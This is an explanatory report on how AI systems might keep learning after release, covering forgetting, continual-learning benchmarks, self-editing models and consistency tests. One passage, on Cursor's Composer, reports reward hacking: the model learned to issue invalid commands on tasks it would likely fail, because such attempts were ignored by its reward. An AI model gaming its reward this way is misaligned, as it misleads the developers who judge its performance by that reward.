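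Plasticity, the ability to learn new things, can conflict with stability, the ability to retain old ones, most severely when learning changes a network's weights. A network trained further on new material can lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, traces this finding to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work.

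A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how learning a new task can make a network worse at an old one. Given inputs x₁ and x₂, it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task is to output 4 for the inputs (1, 1), which it does when both weights are 2. Its new task is to output 5 for the inputs (1, 0). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on the new task, (w₁ − 5)². Only w₁ affects this error, so training raises w₁ from 2 to 5 and leaves w₂ at 2. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it outputs 5 + 2 = 7 instead of 4.

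Weights of 5 and −1 would solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. Training didn't reach them because the error no longer included the old example. A language model has billions of weights, but many of them also contribute to several abilities, and training on new material changes them without accounting for the effect on the other abilities. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes such methods as reducing catastrophic forgetting without eliminating it.

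A system with fixed weights can't forget in this way, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved records only move the conflict elsewhere. If the assistant saves every correction, old and new instructions compete for space in the context window, but if it saves very little, it learns slowly. It may also do worse at an old task, even though its weights haven't changed, because software retrieved the wrong note.

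### Choosing the tasks and the control

A learning test needs tasks with enough in common that experience with one can help with another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing controlled task sequences, designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working, with naive sequences that didn't guarantee any reuse. The tasks covered coding, research and language reasoning, and the systems learned through saved memories, with no change to their weights.

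The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences separated them more clearly on plasticity. Memory often helped little on naive sequences and held-out tasks, and sometimes made performance worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks can therefore make a good learner look bad. But a benchmark with reuse built in may overstate how much a system would learn in an ordinary job, where much of the work has no useful precedent.

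The order of the tasks also matters. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five domains of 100 tasks each, arranged by difficulty and by how much later tasks can reuse earlier skills. It compares doing the tasks in sequence with doing each one independently. Working in sequence generally helped, but the gains varied substantially between models and domains. Asawa and colleagues shuffle the order within each stage of a task where they can and average several runs to reduce the effect of a lucky order.

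Testers also have to decide how much feedback to give. If they tell a system that its answer was wrong, it can look for the mistake. Without feedback, it can only check its conclusions against later data.

The kind of learning a test can detect depends on what the system may keep between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave eleven model variants the same fixed sequence of tasks with their weights frozen, but let their harnesses keep reusable material from one task to the next. Such a test can detect learning through notes and saved procedures, but not through changes to the weights.

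The fresh-start control is the easiest part to get wrong, because a system may succeed on a second attempt by luck. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran its tasks three times without memory and separately analysed 68 tasks that the agents failed every time. On these, a measure of whether the new code worked rose from 18.1% without memory to between 23.2% and 28.6% with it. This makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. A system with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and it still has a 20% chance on the next attempt even if memory doesn't help. A cleaner comparison would add another run without memory that wasn't used to choose the tasks.

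Even a real improvement may not last. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) object in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that developers usually tune an agent against one fixed benchmark and report the improvement as a stable property of their method. Testing stability requires moving the agent on to new tasks and then checking whether the improvement remains.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues designed their six tasks so that a system can't do well from general knowledge alone. The items in each task share a hidden pattern that the system has to discover from experience. The table gives the normalized gain, calculated from their published totals, of the leading system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window.

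| Task | Number of items | What a system can learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those now silent | 24% |
| Fixing software | 19 bug reports | Where things are in two projects and how to test them | 23% |
| Patient studies | 20 data sets | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | 7% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database is organized | 25% |
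| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% |
| Sales forecasting | 12 forecasts | How sales grow in three stores | 71% |

The system's gains average 25.4%, the highest of the 12 systems in the study. Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of that. Without it, the average would be about 16%, so the overall average is a poor guide to how much the system would learn on a new kind of task.

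Some of the systems kept the entire history, while others used notes or dedicated memory software. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than memory software, though their scores support this more strongly than their gains do. With GPT-5.4, the normalized gain was 20.2% for the memory program Mem0 and 20.1% for the full history. Another memory method, ACE, gained only 8.6% and was the most expensive of the 12, at $62.80 per full run.

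The gains also depend on fresh-start scores, which the researchers measured only once for each system and task. In their task-by-task results, the margin of error for gain is the same as for the score itself, so it doesn't account for luck in the fresh-start run. On the patient studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had both the largest gain and the lowest score of any system. Its fresh-start total was −1.58, compared with 0.58 for the same model without a notepad. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the highest score on that task but, like System A, gained nothing.

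By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard showed Sonnet 4.6 gaining 24.1% both with its full history and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-5.4 now gained more with Mem0 (22.4%) than with its full history (18.9%). The leaderboard still had the same 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or its rivals learn better from experience.

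### How experience can mislead a system

Experience sometimes made performance worse, even where the average effect was positive. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (a standard compulsory bet) over 120 hands with a notepad, but about 317 when it started every hand fresh. Five of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it, though some of those losses could be due to chance.

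In the logs of the sales task, one agent overreacted to its latest results. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York, and forecast that sales of one bed frame would stay flat at about 228 a year. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast 321 sales, growing 16% a year to 580 four years later. It had several earlier years of evidence to weigh against these two rounds of feedback.

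Other agents didn't use what they had already seen. In the fifteenth data set of the patient task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The data set lacked the variables that defined 28 of these groups, but earlier studies had included them. The agent dismissed the 28 groups as belonging to a different study and gave them all the same estimates.

Failure to revise a belief is harder to spot, because a belief that is now false may have been useful before. Halfway through the database task, the researchers added a column with updated electronics prices but left the old column in place. A query that uses the old column still runs without an error but returns an outdated price. Asawa and colleagues report that systems commonly held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The researchers don't give a count, so it is unclear how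 much of the lost score this explains.

A test could compare an experienced system's scores just after the change with those of a system starting fresh. If the experienced system does worse, its old knowledge is getting in the way, and the number of questions it needs to catch up measures how quickly it revises its beliefs.

The study does divide gain after a change, assigning gain on the first item to stability and gain on the remaining items to plasticity. The stability part is bound to be small, since only five of the 120 poker hands come first in a stage. The division can also misclassify failures. The agent that ignored earlier patient studies failed to reuse old knowledge, but it did so on the third data set in its stage, so the loss counts against plasticity. Only the poker task returns to earlier opponents, so most of what the study calls stability is closer to generalization, or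 carrying knowledge into a changed setting.

### Practicing with a robot

More recent models have taken a test that includes practice. On 25 November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) released AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practices for five episodes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. This is a sensible test of generalization because movements memorized for one room won't be enough in the next.

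Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score of the nine models, 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for moving around a warehouse, but grasping objects was a persistent problem. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

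These scores were recorded after practice, so they don't measure how much the practice helped. A model that could cross a warehouse on its first attempt would get the same full marks as one that needed all five episodes to learn how. In the laundry task, practice may have improved the robot's approach to the machine without improving its grip enough to finish the job. Running each model on the same ten scenes without notes or code would provide a baseline for comparison.

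Saved code could plausibly make a large difference. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, new control software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. According to Laurente-Ticong, the same model then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts instead of five, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. However, the harness changed between tests, so the result doesn't show that a model would write equally useful code during five practice episodes.

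*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) provides the control that the humanoid scores lack by testing agents on 100 advanced tasks in simulated environments, both without preparation and after two related basic tasks. The advanced tasks combine what the agent practiced in new ways, so an improvement would be evidence of generalization as well as plasticity.

### What a human comparison would add

These tests still lack human scores. Two or three experts reviewed each task in Continual Learning Bench and judged that a system with memory should be able to improve at it, but the study reports no human results. Snorkel AI was still working on human baselines for some tasks in November. Laurente-Ticong's report on the robot test gives no human scores either.

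Even an excellent human learner would fall well short of a 100% normalized gain, because the maximum scores assume someone who already knows everything there is to learn. In the database task, the maximum requires answering all 40 questions correctly without any exploratory queries, which nobody could do on the first question, before learning how the database is organized. In radio monitoring, it requires reporting, from the first scan, channels that may not transmit until much later. A normalized gain of 25% therefore does not mean that a system learned a quarter of what a person would.

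The results show that systems with fixed weights can improve over a sequence of tasks but often use their experience badly. Whether people would use the same experience better on these tasks is an open question. A clerk, for example, might notice the changed price column at once or trust the old one for a week.

Measuring human gain also requires a separate control group, because a tester can't wipe a person's memory between questions. One group could answer all 40 database questions in order, while each person in the control group answered a single question without having seen the others. With ten people per question, the control group alone would need 400 recruits. A tester interested mainly in belief revision could recruit far fewer by using controls only for the last few questions before the database changes and the first few after.

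## Adding learning after training, and judging whether it counts

If an AI office assistant misfiles an invoice and an employee corrects it, developers have at least five ways to carry the correction over to the next week's work. The table lists them from the smallest change to the model to the largest.

| Method | Where the lesson goes | What it can restore | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
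| Longer context | The text the model reads with each request | Anything still in the window | Reading everything again each time | The model overlooks the lesson |
| Retrieved records | A store that software searches | Facts and past cases from months ago | Building and searching the store | The software fetches the wrong record |
| Notes and code | Files the system writes for itself | Procedures it can spell out | Working out the right rule | The system keeps applying a wrong rule |
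| Small added weights | Extra numbers beside the fixed ones | Facts and habits, with nothing to reread | A training run for each update | The lesson doesn't carry over to new cases |
| Updated main weights | The model itself | In principle, any ability | Training and retesting the whole model | Damage to other abilities |

### Learning with fixed weights

A longer context takes the least engineering and gives the model the employee's exact words, but the model has to process that context again for every request. If the corrections and old invoices come to 50,000 tokens and the assistant files 1,000 invoices a day in separate conversations, it processes 50 million tokens of this material a day, unless the software can save some of that computation.

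Retrieval reduces how much text the model has to read for each new case. In a common design, software splits the records into passages, and a separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a new invoice arrives, the software does the same to it and copies the few passages with the closest lists into the context window. This works well when the new case looks like the old one. But a correction about a French hotel bill may contain the rule for a Polish taxi receipt, and a search based on the receipt could easily miss it.

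A system can avoid that problem by writing down the general rule, such as "check the tax code on any foreign bill before choosing a folder", or by writing a script to do the filing. Getting the rule right from one or two cases is hard, and the sales agent in Continual Learning Bench failed to do it. A script also keeps filing the old way after the firm reorganizes its folders.

### Small sets of added weights

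Training can store a lesson in weights without changing the original ones. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A developer can keep a different B and A for each customer, or delete them to get the original model back. While B and A are active, they affect every request, so they can still interfere with old abilities.

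### SEAL: a model that writes its own training notes

Someone still has to decide what to train on, and the original text is often poor material. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to prepare the material itself. Their method, SEAL, repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, a note might say that work began around 1924.
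2. Software trains a LoRA on the passage and the notes.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software rewards the notes that led to the best answers by training the model to write more like them.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, answered correctly without the passage. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages in one training run.

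| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the gains came from the rewriting. After SEAL, the small model's notes were about as useful as GPT-4.1's for single passages and somewhat more useful for 200. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues chose passages it could fully understand in its context window. For a few facts, keeping the text in the window is therefore still more reliable.

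A second experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model sees a few examples of a transformed grid and has to transform another. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose how to vary the examples, for instance by rotating or flipping them, and set training options such as the number of passes. It wrote no notes. It made five training plans for each of eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 plans (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the reward training. A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that the model went from solving no puzzles to solving over 70% of them, but the 72.5% is the share of plans that worked, not the share of puzzles solved.

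The researchers had also kept only puzzles that this model could solve with the best training settings, so a hand-designed plan scored 100%. The experiment shows that a very small model can learn to choose good settings where they exist, but it gives little evidence of how many ordinary ARC-AGI puzzles the method would solve.

Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on those declined gradually but never collapsed. SEAL had no mechanism for protecting old knowledge, and the researchers suggest penalizing notes that cause forgetting. The method is also slow to train. Judging one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing an updated model. A round with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.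 Every passage also needs questions with known answers, which an office's own documents don't come with.

### A model that edits its weights directly

SEAL's model wrote its own training material, but ordinary training updated its weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors had a model with 27 billion weights choose the changes to those weights itself. It received its weights and graded answers to practice math problems, and could test an edit by running itself up to 20 times, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

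Each of the preprint's eight consecutive sessions began with the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, although the abstract's description of accuracy that "only rises" sounds like continual learning. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew its work in the other five. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and by late November nobody appeared to have replicated the result. The experiment is evidence that a model can repair weaknesses in a skill it already has, but not that it can learn a firm's filing procedure and then a second procedure without losing the first.

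### Nested learning

Other researchers want to build the ability to learn into the network from the start. Current language models have parts that change at only two speeds. Attention, which relates the tokens in the context window to one another, responds to every new token, while the feedforward layers, which hold knowledge from training, don't change after release. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

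The researchers, most of them at Google, replace the feedforward layers with a series of memory modules that update at different rates. For example, one module might update every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand and another every million. The fast module picks up a new fact quickly but soon overwrites it, while the slow one changes little and so keeps what it has stored. When a fast module loses something, the system may partly recover it from a slower one. The name "nested learning" comes from treating each module as a learner with its own task, inside a larger and slower learning process.

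Their model, Hope, combines these modules with a component that learns its own rule for changing itself. The researchers tested it on learning a new language, learning categories introduced in stages, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and finding information in long texts, and call the results "promising". These tasks are much closer to continual learning than a fixed exam is, though none resembles a year of office work. Behrouz and colleagues also modeled only how the brain stabilizes a memory soon after an event, leaving out the later replay of memories during sleep, which they consider at least as important.

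### Keeping a network able to learn

A network trained for a long time may gradually lose its ability to learn, until it does worse on a new task than a network that starts from random weights. This problem is less familiar than forgetting. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, using long sequences of tasks made from MNIST and ImageNet, two collections of labeled images. It happened with many network designs and training methods.

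Their group, which includes the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, proposed continual backpropagation as a remedy. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. The continual version also resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values after each example, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. In their tests, this appeared to preserve the network's ability to learn indefinitely. However, a simpler method, which penalizes large weights and adds small random changes, also reduced the problem a lot.

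These were image classifiers. Language models may need the remedy less because they are transformers. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past examples and processed them with a transformer. The loss of plasticity disappeared on their tasks with ordinary backpropagation. They conjecture that in-context learning is the reason.

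Continual backpropagation doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" with two ingredients. One is the regular supply of new random units. The other is a separate step size for each weight, which the network learns along with everything else. If E is the error, each weight wᵢ changes by its own step size αᵢ times the slope of the error:

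wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ × ∂E/∂wᵢ.

Weights that matter for old knowledge would get tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly change them.

The two-weight network that forgot its old task shows why Sutton needs both per-weight step sizes and new units. The network had to keep giving 4 for the inputs (1, 1) while learning to give 5 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the new example, so with step sizes alone the network either forgets the old task or never learns the new one. It can do both if it gains a unit that outputs 1 when the second input is 0, and 0 otherwise, with a weight that starts at 0. If w₁ has a tiny step size and the new weight a large one, training raises the new weight to about 3 and leaves w₁ near 2. The network then gives 2 + 3 = 5 on the new task and still gives 2 + 2 = 4 on the old one.

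In this example, the right unit was chosen by hand. A real network would have to find useful units among many random ones, and Sutton described combining the two ingredients well as a goal for the next couple of years. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in his new company's first published tests, a network with learned step sizes could pick out a real pattern in noise where standard training failed. The tests do not yet show that a large language model can learn new skills without losing old ones.

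### Sutton and Javed's case for learning from experience

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded that company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn from a continuous stream of experience without storing or replaying it, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. Their main argument, the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. Any system's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and no amount of training before release can make it fit every situation. They conclude that a system will do better if it can adjust its approximation to its own part of the world.

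They apply the same argument to synthetic data, which is training material that software generates. Sutton thinks relying on it is "a big mistake", because a simulated world is tiny compared with the real one and people have to decide which simulations are good. The interviewers raised self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep correcting those simulators after seeing what happens on real roads, and asked why the system shouldn't make those corrections itself.

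The hypothesis is a strong reason to expect useful systems to need to keep adapting. It doesn't establish that they must change their weights to do so, since an assistant that writes better notes every week is also adapting to its part of the world. Javed accepts that some learning can happen in the context, but argues that this isn't enough because current systems can't form new concepts from experience and plan with them. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for their whole lives.

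Sutton and Javed accept training before release but think models should keep learning afterward, so they disagree with some of their critics less than headlines suggest. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that learning by imitation and learning from rewards complement each other. But Javed doubts that developers can add the new algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes while it acquires its knowledge. If he is right, developers will need to train a new foundation model. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, and he and Sutton have a company that depends on investors accepting this.

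### Products whose weights change in use

Some commercial models already learn from their users. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

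0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The model had mostly learned when to suggest nothing.

By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns billions of tokens of user activity into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks the new version on a set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The model also learned to exploit the reward. Because the software ignored attempts containing an invalid command, Composer began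 issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer is a real product that learns lastingly from experience, but the experience comes from many users. Javed complains that he can't teach his own copy of a model anything without competing with 100,000 other users. The start-up Trajectory offers something closer to what he wants. According to Inc. Russia, its platform retrains a customer's own copy of an open model on feedback from that customer's work. Neither Composer nor a retrained open model is a general assistant on the scale of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

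Safety is one reason not to let a model keep learning after release. The Mint columnist, a technology lawyer, points out that developers can rely on pre-release tests only because the model's weights then stay the same. If the weights keep changing, the tests describe only the model as it was when tested. A small model might outgrow the size limits that regulators use to decide which models need scrutiny, and further training might erase its safety training. He says that safety is "probably" all that is stopping the laboratories, but he quotes none of them. The forgetting in SEAL and the damage that Javed expects from simple updates give laboratories enough technical reason for caution.

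Cursor deals with this by testing every version. That works for one shared model, but a company that kept separate, changing weights for each of a million customers would need a million sets of tests. Saved notes create a milder form of the same problem. They also change what an assistant does after its release tests, but a person can read them.

### Notes or weights

Keeping notes counts as learning if learning means doing later tasks better because of earlier experience, whatever the mechanism. By that standard, the systems in Continual Learning Bench learned with their weights fixed. Sonya Huang, one of Sutton and Javed's interviewers, described an arrangement in which the weights hold skills that everyone needs and the context holds what is particular to one user. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines "self-edit" broadly enough to include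 changes to the software around a model, although its experiments cover only training data and settings.

The opposing argument is that a note can hold only what the system can put into words or code. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description. Sutton observes that a teacher can tell you the capital of France is Paris but not how to move your tongue to say it. Javed says elite athletes invent private names for things they do and sometimes have no name for them. Much office skill, such as sensing from an email that a customer is about to leave, may also be hard to put into words.

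Defenders of fixed weights reasonably reply that a context window can hold examples as well as rules, so a model might pick up a pattern from 500 old emails without anyone stating it. The weakness of this reply is practical, because models in *LEAPS* generally got worse at learning patterns as the number of examples grew.

SEAL's two experiments differ on whether a model does better with information in its context window or in its weights. The model could use a passage of facts in its context, but answered fewer than half of the questions after learning the passage through its weights. It solved none of the eight puzzles when it had the examples only in context, but could solve all of them after training on the same examples. However, the researchers had selected puzzles that were solvable by training, which biases the comparison in favor of weights. Results from a model with a billion weights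 are also weak evidence of what a much larger model could learn in context.

A better test would give copies of one strong model the same month of practice and the same computing budget, and let them keep different things:

| Copy | What it keeps from practice |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Notes | The notes and code it wrote |
| Examples | Past cases, which software retrieves as needed |
| Weights | Updated weights, with no notes or examples |

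Half of the tasks would depend on a rule that fits in a paragraph, such as a filing procedure, and half on skills that people can't fully explain. To find such skills, the testers could have experts write the best instructions they can, then give those instructions to beginners. If the beginners still do much worse than people who have practiced, the skill is hard to write down. A week later, the testers would give every copy new cases of both kinds, along with old tasks to check for forgetting.

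If notes and examples are enough, the copies that keep them should match the copies with updated weights on both rules and skills. If Sutton and Javed are right, the copies with notes should match on the rules but do worse on the skills, even with more notes. A poor result for the copies with updated weights would be harder to interpret, because the training method alone might have caused it. The testers would have to try several methods before concluding that the weights didn't need to change.

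## Testing whether a model is consistent

A model working as an office assistant may store a correction, in its notes or its weights, but apply it to one invoice and ignore it on an identical invoice an hour later. Hassabis names consistency as one of the missing abilities, but inconsistency can mean at least four different failures, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

| Where the inconsistency appears | Test | Example |
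|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Send the same request several times | The assistant files an invoice correctly in four runs out of five |
| Reworded or rearranged versions | Change the wording, names or order, but not the correct answer | A model prefers whichever job applicant it reads about first |
| Logically linked questions | Ask questions whose answers constrain one another | A model can name an actor's mother but not that woman's son |
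| Hard and easy tasks | Compare tasks that people find hard with tasks they find easy | A model writes a long program but misidentifies a line in a two-line one |

Testers should first ask the model the same question several times. If its answers vary, it will also appear to react to a new wording, even if the wording makes no difference.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose two systems each complete 90% of tasks on average. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The other is predictable and always solves the same 90% of tasks but never the rest. A tester picks a task at random and gives it to each system eight times.

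| Result | Erratic system | Predictable system |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% | 90% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | Over 99.99% | 90% |

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one does. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k for agents that operate a computer. Only repeating the same task would separate the two systems, because if each were given eight different random tasks, both would have a 43% chance of solving all eight.

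Which system is more useful depends on whether someone can check the results. If software can detect a failure, the erratic system can try again until it succeeds, while the predictable one will never do the tenth task. Without such a check, an employer would probably prefer the predictable system and give the tenth task to a person.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks. GAIA contributed 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had survived an earlier check for errors. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is

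(2p − 1)².

This score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all tasks, the erratic system's true score is 0.64 and the predictable system's is 1.

Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two years of new releases had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, a broader measure that also covers robustness and whether an agent can predict its own failures. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

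Another possible reason comes from the formula. A model that solves 10% or 90% of tasks on average can't score below 0.64, whereas one that solves half of them can score anywhere from 0 to 1. A weak model can therefore look very consistent by failing the same tasks every time, so the score means little without the accuracy next to it. Five runs are also few, and would give the erratic system an average score of about 0.71, somewhat higher than it should be.

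Some of the variation arises because software picks each token partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues removed this randomness where they could, but reasoning models don't offer the setting, so they ran those with the defaults. Small rounding differences on a busy server can also change an answer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* adds two other possible causes: ambiguous instructions and plans that change from run to run. If "file this under travel" could refer to either of two folders, a clearer instruction may help an agent that alternates between them more than a better memory would.

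### Changing the words

The best-known test of altered questions uses GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The new versions needed the same steps as the originals, but most of the 25 models did worse on them, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. One possible reason for the drops is contamination, since the models may have trained on the original problems, which had been online for years.

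Mirzadeh and colleagues also argued that scores varied too much from one set of 100 problems to the next for models that really reason. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. But chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a test-taker has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard error for a set of 100 is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points,

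and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread shows that the models made mistakes on problems they could sometimes solve, but it doesn't show that they were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by chance. The researchers added to each problem a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse with such remarks, though the often-quoted drop of 65% was for Phi-3-mini, a small model.

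Newer models mostly handle these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) retested models on the same 100 problems in August 2026. Irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, and rewording had little effect on the stronger models. Some of them may have trained on the problems, so results on harder material are more informative. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while the performance of models with publicly available weights fell far more. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer.

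Leading models are still inconsistent on some tasks. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted the output of short programs correctly 99% of the time with the original inputs and about 80% with altered ones. It was right on every input for only 56% of the programs. The accuracy of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano barely declined, and it was right on every input for 83%. The paper suggests that compressing the smaller model may have made it more robust, but a difference in how long the two models reasoned could also explain the result.

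The evidence on whether reasoning makes models more consistent is mixed. On altered coding tasks in *TREAT* (2025), reasoning models such as GPT-5 stayed within about 3% of their original scores on average, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lost more than 20%. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading systems. Typing errors are a harsher test than paraphrasing because they can remove information.

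Single examples can exaggerate the problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that rephrasing one olympiad-level problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The organizers chose that problem to show that their alterations could disrupt a strong model, so the result doesn't show how often rephrasing has this effect. Rabanser and colleagues, who studied agents more broadly, found that most coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, but that sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied a great deal between models.

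### Swapping two options

Companies and researchers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The order of the answers shouldn't matter, so a tester can present each pair in both orders and count how often the preferred answer changes.

Models often change their verdict when the order of the options is swapped. In a benchmark that the developer LechMazur (2026) announced in April, models compare stories. The lowest flip rate was 20%, for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, which also left many pairs unresolved. In one worked example, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting chose whichever story came first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a November study of model judges in several languages, found that on average only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing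 the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

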